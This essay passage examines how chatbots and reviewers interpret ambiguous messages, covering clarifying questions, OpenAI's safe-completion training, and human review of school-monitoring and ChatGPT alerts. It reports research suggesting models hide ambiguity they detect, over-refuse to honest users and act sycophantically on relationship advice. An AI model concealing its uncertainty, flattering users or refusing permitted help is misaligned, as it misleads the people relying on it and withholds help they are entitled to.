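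The tester could check the message in a similar way, using a separate conversation for each question: how likely is it that the sender is mainly annoyed, mainly indifferent or mainly sincere? If the answers were 70%, 40% and 30%, they would add up to 140%, so at least one would be too high. Answers that pass this test could still be wrong, because any three that add up to 100% would pass, including 95%, 3% and 2%.

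## What can a model do instead of guessing?

Suppose a man deciding about his weekend asks a chatbot what "Fine. Do what you want." means, and the chatbot can't tell. It could ask for the missing context, set out the possible readings, or give advice that doesn't depend on which one is right. Only saying that it can't tell would be little use to him. When the unclear words are the user's own, the chatbot can choose a reply that suits most of the people who might have typed them.

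### Asking the user

The chatbot might ask, "Had you two been arguing about this trip, or were you just making plans?" In the earlier invented example, knowing whether there had been an argument raises a reader's best possible accuracy from 66% to 90%.

All of that gain comes from the 30% of cases without a quarrel, where the best answer changes to "not annoyed" and accuracy rises from 10% to 90%. After a quarrel, the chatbot would have said "annoyed" without asking. If relaxed planning made annoyance 60% likely instead of 10%, the best answer would be "annoyed" whatever the man replied, and his reply would affect only how confident the chatbot should be.

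The man may also describe the situation wrongly, for instance because he didn't notice that his partner thought they were quarrelling. If he describes it correctly 80% of the time, asking him raises accuracy to only 74%.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) also uses the principle that a model should ask only when the answer would change the result. It applies this principle to conversations where a user's words could refer to any of several objects, such as jackets. The method adds a small trained component that decides whether a language model should ask or answer. This component was better than two existing training methods at choosing how many questions to ask.

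Models without such training seldom ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous. But when the task was to answer the questions, even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

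The difference between recognising ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would have recognised all the ambiguous ones. The instructions for the second task were also to answer, which must have discouraged the models from asking for clarification. All ten models are now old.

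Su and Cardie also found that models asked for clarification even less often when they received relevant Wikipedia passages with the question. The passages made the questions look answerable but often didn't show which meaning the user had in mind. A long account of the couple's relationship might have a similar effect on a chatbot, even if it left out whether they had been quarrelling. Nobody seems to have tested this.

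Newer models don't necessarily ask more questions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed instructions to place pieces, some of which were easy to confuse. GPT-5 asked by far the most questions, and nearly all of them named the confusing piece. GPT-4.1 and the more recent GPT-5.5 asked so rarely that the researchers couldn't show that the models asked at the right moments.

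There is less evidence on how much asking helps. *AQuA* (2026) tested two small models on 100 highly ambiguous questions about images. After one clarifying hint, one model answered 80% correctly and the other 73%. But GPT-5 wrote the hints to resolve the ambiguity, whereas a real user may not know the answer to a chatbot's question. The paper also doesn't report the models' scores on those 100 questions without a hint, so we can't tell how much the hint helped.

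### Asking the person who wrote it

The man can describe the situation, but only his partner can say what she meant. A chatbot can tell him that it would be guessing and suggest that he ask her tonight whether she'd rather he stayed.

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) compared asking people about their views with trying to imagine them. In the last of its 25 experiments, one member of each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used any strategy they liked, some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, and others first spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

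| Strategy | Exactly right, out of 20 | Confidence, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 7.30 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 7.05 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 7.00 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 6.65 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.60 | 7.55 |

Asking the partner questions clearly improved accuracy, but only on the statements the couple had discussed. Imagining the partner's day didn't help, and the small drop in exact answers that followed could be chance. Across all 25 experiments, however, taking another person's perspective slightly reduced accuracy. In a separate survey, 68% of people expected it to help.

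People naturally predict answers better after hearing them, but surprisingly, those who had asked were not noticeably more confident than the others. Every group thought it had got about 13 to 15 statements exactly right, far more than it had.

The experiment probably makes asking look more effective than it would be for the man. People have little reason to hide their opinions on survey statements, but his partner may not want to admit that she is annoyed. The conversation may also change her mind. Couples who discussed all the statements gave more similar opinions afterwards than couples in the first group, which Eyal and colleagues think may be because the partners influenced each other.

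In the study, which tested people rather than chatbots, participants who knew their partners well gained nothing from imagining their partners' day in detail. A chatbot that describes how hurt the sender must have felt is doing something similar, but it has only five words to go on, and the detail it adds contains no new information about her.

### Separating what he reported from what the model inferred

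If the man can't ask her yet, the chatbot could reply: "You told me you asked about a weekend away and she wrote this. The rest is my inference. She may be annoyed, she may not care either way, or she may mean exactly what she says."

This follows a proposal by Yuan and colleagues, who found that models rarely left such questions open. They recommend that a model distinguish what the user reported from its own inferences, and offer several plausible readings "without prematurely ranking or dismissing them". They left testing to future work, so there is no direct evidence yet that such replies help people understand each other or make better decisions.

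A user can get part of this by changing the prompt. As earlier sections described, models worded nearly all their explanations as possibilities when asked for a list, and asking them to consider the speaker's knowledge and motives made two of three models exaggerate less. But people who want to know what a message means presumably don't often think to ask for a list.

An unranked list can also mislead. Suppose the probability of annoyance is 66%, but the man sees three readings listed side by side and takes them to be equally likely. He would then put annoyance at 33%, and his expected Brier score (the measure from the previous section, where lower is better) would be 0.33. That is slightly worse than the 0.31 he would get if a chatbot had convinced him that annoyance was 95% likely.

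The unranked list does better when the model's estimate is unreliable. Quarrels may be less common than the model assumes, so that the true probability of annoyance is 0.26. In that case, a man who believes the list scores 0.20, which is better than the 0.35 scored by one who believes the model's estimate of 0.66. An unranked list is therefore a reasonable choice when the model has no good basis for ranking the readings, but it leaves out useful information when the model has one.

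Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, supports ranking in the second case. It says Claude should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and it treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as a form of dishonesty. An unranked list would meet this standard if the evidence were balanced, but not if the list hid a clear favourite.

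A better reply would rank the possible readings and give the reason for the ranking, for example, "I'd guess annoyed, because 'Fine' had already answered you and she went on. But I don't know how she usually texts." The man can then correct the guess if his partner always writes like that. However, this reply is longer and could cause more worry, since someone who already fears the worst may remember only the first reading.

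### Advice that holds whatever she meant

The man also has to decide what to do. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model could look for a response that protects the user's agency whatever the other person intended, instead of answering "what did they mean?" For example, the chatbot could suggest that he write, "Thanks. I'd like to go, but I'll stay if it matters to you. Does it?" This gives her a chance to say so if she is annoyed, and she only has to send one short reply if she isn't.

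To compare this with his other options, suppose he rates the outcomes from 0 to 10 (invented ratings):

| Choice | If she is annoyed | If she isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the trip | 6 | 2 |
| Go without saying more | 0 | 10 |
| Send the message, then decide | 7 | 9 |

Sending the message is better than cancelling in both cases. It is also better on average than going without a word if the chance that she is annoyed is above one in eight. The estimates above, 66% and 26%, are far apart but lead to the same advice, so the chatbot doesn't need to know what she meant, or even to estimate the probability well.

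Sometimes no single action works on every reading. If the man's friends need an answer in ten minutes and his partner isn't replying, he has to choose. The chatbot can then say what its advice depends on: "If you two have been arguing about these weekends, I'd tell your friends no for now. If she often says 'fine' and means it, I'd say yes." The man can follow whichever advice fits his situation, which gives him some of the benefit of a clarifying question without having to answer one.

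Yuan and colleagues only proposed this kind of advice, so it is unclear whether it helps people act more wisely. It can easily become too general, since "communicate openly" suits almost every situation but helps in few. It also covers only the interpretations the model thought of. If the partner had threatened the man before, her message might be a warning, and asking her what she meant could put him at risk.

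### When the unclear intent is the user's own

Sometimes the user's own intent is unclear. Suppose a chatbot helping a man write a wedding speech suggests cutting a paragraph, and he replies, "Fine. Do what you want." He may be agreeing, or he may be fed up because he likes that paragraph.

Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message, then finding the best response to all the people who might plausibly have sent it in that context. It describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like *policies* than individual choices", because many people with different intentions send the same words.

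Suppose 800 of 1,000 people who reply this way about a speech are happy with the cut and 200 would rather keep the paragraph (invented figures). Cutting it without comment would annoy the 200, and asking "Are you upset with me?" would puzzle most of the 800. The chatbot could instead reply, "I've cut it and saved the old paragraph below in case you want it back." The 800 would read one extra sentence, the 200 could undo the change at once, and the chatbot wouldn't have to work out which group this man belongs to.

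The best policy depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how many people want each thing. If the chatbot were about to delete the only copy of the speech, it should ask first, even if 990 of the 1,000 people would be happy with the result. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to dangerous requests. Claude should refuse some of them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It should help with others even if most senders mean harm, because the harm they could do is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

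OpenAI has built a similar idea into training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. (The lead author is not the Yuan who studied ambiguous social situations.) The older model o3 gave full technical details about setting off fireworks remotely when the request was worded neutrally, but refused to give them when the wording sounded more suspicious.

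The new method judges the content of the answer instead. During training, a reply earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes offering a safe alternative when the model can't do what the user asked. For the fireworks request, the scores might look like this (invented figures):

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
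| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Safety standards, and what to ask a supplier | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The third reply gets the highest reward whether the user runs a display company or wants to hurt someone.

The OpenAI researchers tested the method against refusal training, using two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the versions' replies to real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of replies safe from the version trained with the new method, compared with 87% from the version trained to refuse. They also found the new method's replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is fairly good evidence that a model can be more helpful, and no less safe, without getting better at guessing what users intend.

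Intent still matters when the user states it. A model trained this way should refuse someone who says he wants to blow up a building, even if it would otherwise give him the information he asks for. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes judging outputs as a growing approach in safety research, but its method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing and only makes the refusals more constructive.

Honest users with unusual needs lose the most when a model withholds details that could help someone else do harm. For example, a licensed fireworks technician who wanted numbers gets a list of standards instead.

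The approach also only partly works for the man with his partner's message. The person with the speech wants a better one, which a chatbot can provide without settling what he meant by "Fine". But the man wants to know what his partner meant, so even good advice doesn't answer his question if it avoids her intent.

### Users who want a verdict

One reasonable objection is that people ask what a message meant because they want to be told, and a chatbot that answers with questions and lists is tiresome. *When to Ask, When to Answer* treats the time and effort each question takes from the user as a drawback, and Yuan and colleagues accept that people often find a coherent account and a next step helpful. Anthropic's constitution also says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically the safe choice.

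The objection is strongest when little depends on the answer. In the example, asking about a quarrel prevents a wrong reading 24% of the time, so the question is worth asking if a wrong reading is more than about four times as bad as having to answer it. If the man is right about the quarrel only 80% of the time, asking prevents a wrong reading just 8% of the time, so a wrong reading has to be more than twelve times as bad. A misunderstanding about a weekend away could easily be that bad, but if the message was about pizza, the chatbot should just say "she probably doesn't mind".

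A chatbot can also give its best guess and ask a question in the same reply. It could write: "She's probably a bit annoyed, but that's a guess. If you'd been arguing about the trip, I'd check with her before you book. If not, I'd take her at her word. Which was it?" The man can read this in a few seconds and ignore the question if he likes.

Users' preferences are also an imperfect guide to what helps them. In Eyal and colleagues' experiment, people who had asked their partners did much better than the rest but were hardly more confident. If chatbot users are similar, they will notice the bother of a question more than its benefit and give higher ratings to chatbots that guess. Su and Cardie suggest, but didn't test, that training on such ratings already teaches models to hide the ambiguity they detect.

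Developers could reward models for asking good questions instead of guessing. Training can probably change such habits, since Claude's rate of sycophancy on relationship guidance roughly halved between two versions. We don't yet know how many questions people will put up with when they are worried about a partner.

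## When does human review make a machine's reading safer to act on?

When schools and technology companies use software to interpret what people write, a common safeguard is to have a person review each reading before anyone acts on it. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the reviewer can find out something the software couldn't. The man who asks a chatbot about "Fine. Do what you want." knows how his partner usually texts and can ask her what she meant. He also decides what to do with the chatbot's answer, and he will have to explain himself if he cancels the trip for nothing. At a school or technology company, the software's output often goes to a stranger, who may then call a parent or the police.

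### The argument for a reviewer

The argument for human review assumes that a short text often fits several intentions. The earlier sections support this, but it is as much a problem for people as for software. A reviewer who sees only a five-word message doesn't know about the quarrel that prompted it either.

A wrong reading can also harm someone who isn't there to correct it. The man's partner doesn't know that a chatbot has called her furious, and a student doesn't know that a program has flagged her joke. This is a good reason for some kind of check. How thorough it should be depends on what happens next, since a needless chat with a school counsellor does much less damage than a needless arrest.

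Finally, a person can obtain the missing context and be held accountable for the decision. Most of the argument for human review depends on this premise. Models can also obtain some context, by reading a chat history if somebody supplies it or by asking clarifying questions. But monitoring software usually just raises an alert, whereas a teacher can ask the student what she meant.

A clearer difference is that human reviewers can be held accountable in ways a program can't. A parent can demand reasons from a head teacher, who may lose her job over a bad decision. Accountability doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate, though. If people blame a reviewer for dismissing an alert before a shooting but never for a needless police visit, she has a strong reason to uphold doubtful alerts.

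The best argument against human review is that people aren't very good at inferring intent from text. In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, models matched the writers' own labels better than human readers did. In Kruger and colleagues' e-mail experiments, senders expected to be understood better than they were. If a model infers intent more accurately than its reviewer, the reviewer's corrections could easily make the reading less accurate.

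This objection seems right for a reviewer who sees the same words as the software. But the human readers in Li and colleagues' study had only a minute or two per post and couldn't ask the writer anything, so their scores are weak evidence about a reviewer who can read the writer's earlier messages or call the writer.

### What outside knowledge adds

*Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much extra information helps people interpret messages from cybercrime communities. The researchers picked 100 messages from the chat service Discord that looked hard to understand because of slang, abbreviations or code words. Three graduate students wrote down what they thought each message meant, first from the message alone, then with the 20 messages before and after it. In the last round, they could use the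 channel's full history, web searches, dictionaries and a locally run language model.

The students then agreed on a reference answer for each message, which a security expert reviewed. Three other students compared every interpretation with the reference answer. The table shows how many out of 100 matched:

| Reader | Message alone | With 40 nearby messages | Full history and outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
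| People (average of three) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | Not tested |

Given the same text, the models did far better than the students, which supports the objection. The students improved greatly once they could look things up. They could often work out the general topic from nearby messages, but not what a particular term meant. The models had trouble with local knowledge too. One message read "How much djs left?", where "djs" meant David Jones, an Australian department store, and the model took it to be about discounts.

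The students' score of 62.7 is probably too high. They wrote the reference answers right after the last round, so their interpretations from that round were more likely to match. They also had help from a language model. Okatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show that people use the full history better than a model would, because no model received it.

The students' low starting scores may be just as unrepresentative, because the students were working in Japanese on messages full of English slang. A moderator who had spent a year in those channels would surely have understood more.

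The students also couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong. In the last round, their average confidence was 78.5 out of 100 for interpretations that matched the reference answer and 75.8 for those that missed its core meaning. An organisation would gain very little accuracy by acting only when its reviewer feels sure.

A web search wouldn't help with "Fine. Do what you want." because the message contains no slang and the missing knowledge is private to the couple. Still, the study suggests that a reviewer's access to information can matter much more than her skill at reading.

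### Ten threats in 100,000 messages

Context is especially valuable when the software is meant to detect something rare. Suppose a school district's software scans 100,000 messages, of which 10 are real threats (all figures here are invented). The software has a *sensitivity* (recall) of 90% and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning that it does not flag 99% of harmless messages.

Among 100,000 messages containing 10 threats, the detector flags 9 of the threats and 1% of the harmless messages, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Although it classifies about 99% of messages correctly, fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, because harmless messages outnumber threats by about 10,000 to one.

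Now a person reviews every alert. A reviewer who sees only the flagged words upholds 80% of the real threats and dismisses 80% of the false alarms. A reviewer who also sees the conversation history upholds 90% of the real threats and dismisses 98% of the false alarms.

| | Real threats upheld | False alarms upheld | Share of upheld alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
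| Reviewer sees only the words | 7.2 | 200 | 3.5% |
| Reviewer sees the history | 8.1 | 20 | 29% |

The shares follow from a short formula:

odds after review = odds before review × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Before review, the odds that an alert is real are 9 to 1,000. When the first reviewer upholds an alert, those odds rise by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4. When the second reviewer upholds one, they rise by a factor of 0.9/0.02, or 45. Most of the second reviewer's advantage comes from dismissing false alarms. For every 9 real threats and 1,000 false alarms, she catches only one more threat than the first reviewer but upholds 180 fewer false alarms.

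The figures for the first reviewer probably overstate her accuracy. They depend on her dismissing 80% of the false alarms, but these are harmless messages that the detector classified as threats, and many will look threatening to her for the same reasons. If she dismisses only half of them, she upholds 500 false alarms, and only 1.4% of the alerts she upholds are real.

Even the reviewer with the history is wrong about seven of every ten alerts she upholds. Her decision is therefore a reasonable basis for talking to the student but a poor one for an arrest. Suppose a counsellor then talks to each of the 28 writers and recognises 90% of the real threats and 95% of the false alarms. About 7 real threats and 1 false alarm remain, so 88% of the remaining cases are real. The 90% may be optimistic, since someone planning violence has a strong reason to lie about it.

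Each check also misses some real threats. Of the ten, the detector misses one, the reviewer with the history wrongly dismisses about one more, and the counsellor dismisses just under one more. Review makes an alert safer to act on, but it can also falsely reassure people about a real threat.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

The example assumes that the reviewer thinks about every alert, but knowing that the software has already flagged the message may sway her. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. If the reviewer with the history upheld one alert in ten without reading it and judged the rest as before, she would uphold 118 false alarms instead of 20. The share of real threats among her upheld alerts would fall from 29% to about 6.5%.

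*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites research in which people treated a system's suggestions as strong guidelines and didn't look for more information. It also cites studies of the opposite mistake, in which people ignored good suggestions because they disliked automation. A reviewer who sees a hundred false alarms for every real threat could plausibly make either mistake.

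A meta-analysis combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). On average, then, an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

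The average combines gains and losses. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer of alerts does.

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern:

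| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Spotting a fake review is similar to inferring intent from a short text, because the reader has to decide whether the writer means to deceive. People were bad at it, and involving them lowered the AI's score by four points. On the bird task, people and AI together did better than either alone.

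Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. A rough calculation fits this idea. If people and AI made unrelated errors, someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would classify 95% of the birds and 88% of the hotel reviews correctly. The participants came close to that limit with the birds but fell far short with the reviews.

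A reviewer who sees only the flagged words is probably like the people who judged hotel reviews. A reviewer who also has the history or can talk to the writer is more like the people who judged birds, because she can know more than the software does. This is an inference from other tasks, since the experiments didn't involve reviewers of threats.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern as the 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This mildly supports having software sort messages and a person investigate, instead of having both judge the same words.

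The newer analysis calls for some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its comparison with the better of the human alone and the AI alone rests on 171 of its 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Both analyses use the higher of these two measured scores as the standard. Some of those scores will be high partly by luck, so the true losses may be a little smaller.

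### A joke about Thursday

Lurye's *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025), an Associated Press story, describes what can happen after a false alarm. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, though she isn't. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans.

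Gaggle, a program the school used to monitor students' accounts, detected the message. Officers arrested the girl that morning. Her mother says they interrogated her, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and had a psychologist evaluate her. The mother calls the comment wrong and stupid but says the context showed that it wasn't a threat.

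That context was in the same conversation, so a reviewer could have found it in a minute. The story doesn't make clear who read what before the arrest. Deepfake Watch, citing the education news site The 74, reports that Gaggle combines AI with human moderators. Lightspeed, a rival company, told Teen Vogue that trained specialists help it reduce false alerts. So we can't assume that the girl went to jail because no human was involved.

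The people who saw the message may have felt they had no choice, because Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the software is meant to catch problems before they become police matters, and that the school hadn't used it that way.

In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Over 200 were false alarms about homework. One student says the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

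About a third of the alerts therefore did seem to need attention. That figure isn't comparable with the invented detector's one in a hundred, because Gaggle looks for many kinds of problem, including self-harm, and an alert can deserve attention without being a real threat. Officials in Lawrence say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but the figures don't show how many threats it missed.

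Review in Lawrence worked to the extent that officials dismissed hundreds of alerts, but it didn't spare every student the consequences of a false one. The school called students from a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had detected nudity in their pictures. The software had already deleted the pictures from the students' online drives, so only those who had kept copies elsewhere could show that it was wrong.

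### The account OpenAI banned

Human reviewers can also fail by doing too little. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged an account for violent content, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody. On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge and died from a self-inflicted gunshot wound.

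O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote to the Canadian government that, from what the reviewers could see at the time, they didn't identify the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral to the police. OpenAI told reporters that it set the bar high because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

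Reports disagree about what the reviewers thought. The Wall Street Journal first reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police. In The Standard's retelling, some of them saw signs of real violence and urged the company's leaders to act, but the leaders refused. Fortune (2026) says the group itself decided against alerting the police.

British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, takes the first view. The province alleges that reviewers considered the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, which OpenAI's leadership declined (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). No court has yet tested this claim. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to let officials see the conversations, so outsiders can't judge for themselves (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

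The disagreement matters because the two versions call for different remedies. Better information or more expertise would have helped if the reviewers misjudged the messages, but not if they judged them correctly and their superiors overruled them. In that case, the fault lay in the rule or in who had the power to apply it.

The reviewers may have lacked important context. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that police had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns. The user had also made a simulation of a shopping mall massacre on the gaming platform Roblox. A referral would have combined the conversations OpenAI had with what the police knew about the visits.

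British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the killings. That is possible, but nobody can know what the police would have done with a report about an account that OpenAI had already banned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, because a user who is planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a time to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under the new rules. She also disclosed that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public. Better reading could not have helped with that account's messages before then, because reviewers had not seen them.

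Looser criteria also lead reviewers to uphold more false alarms, an effect the letter doesn't quantify. Suppose the reviewer with the history in the invented example becomes more willing to uphold alerts, and now catches 95% of the real threats but dismisses only 90% of the false alarms. For every 100,000 messages, she upholds about 0.5 more real threats and 80 more false alarms than before, and the share of upheld alerts that are real falls from 29% to 8%. That may be worth it when the alternative is a school shooting, but not if each of those 80 people gets an armed visit.

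### European law on emotion and oversight

These cases happened in the United States and Canada. The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules, but they mostly don't cover software that only reads text. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their *biometric data*, meaning data about the body or behaviour, such as facial images or voice recordings.

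In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission said that analyzing written text doesn't involve biometric data, though analyzing the way a person types does. The guidelines aren't binding on courts. If courts follow them, the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at school and at work covers software that infers anger from a student's face but not software that infers it from her messages.

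Text-reading software can still fall under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems if an organisation uses it for a listed purpose, such as evaluating job applicants. Under these rules, the organisation must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and they should be aware of the danger of automation bias.

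The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### What a reviewer needs, and who pays for it

A reviewer needs the original words, because a label such as "violent threat" is the interpretation she is supposed to check. The photography students could clear themselves only because some of them still had the original pictures. It would probably also help if the reviewer wrote down her own reading before seeing the software's, so that she couldn't defer to it.

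The reviewer also needs the history. The girl's remark about Thursday looks much less like a plan when read after the teasing that came before it. Where possible, someone should also hear from the person who wrote the message. The man who received the message should ask his partner about it, and a school should talk to the student before calling the police, unless the danger seems immediate.

In the invented example, a reviewer who spends two minutes on the flagged words in each of the 1,009 alerts needs about 34 hours. If she spends 20 minutes on each history, she needs 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks, which is too long to leave a real threat unreviewed. If a district buys the software without paying for those hours, its reviewer will in effect see only the flagged words.

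The reviewer must also have the authority to overrule the software in both directions. If a rule sends every apparent threat to the police, she can't stop a report when she thinks the message is a joke. If British Columbia's allegations are true, OpenAI's reviewers had the opposite problem, because they could recommend a referral to the police but couldn't make one.

Review also intrudes on people who threatened nobody. To confirm eight real threats, the reviewer with the history has to read the private conversations of about 1,000 such people, or more than 120 for each threat. The Associated Press article *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that in one year Gaggle alerts flagged nearly 2,200 students in the schools of Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the total. A counsellor there welcomed even the false alarms as a chance to meet students she didn't know.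 One student, whom the school called in over a mildly violent short story, appreciated the concern but thought it could be "a bit much".

Stored messages can also leak. The same district accidentally gave reporters links to screenshots that Gaggle had saved without password protection. Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* describes screenshots of students writing about the most intimate parts of their lives, including suicide attempts. A student who learns of the leak may stop writing about such things, and the school then loses the warnings it was looking for.

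A district could reduce the intrusion by reviewing in stages. One person would read only the flagged words, and a second would open the history only if the first upheld the alert. In the example, the second reviewer would read the conversations of 200 innocent people instead of 1,000. But if the two reviewers' errors were unrelated, they would uphold only 6.5 of the ten real threats, compared with 8.1 when somebody reads every history.
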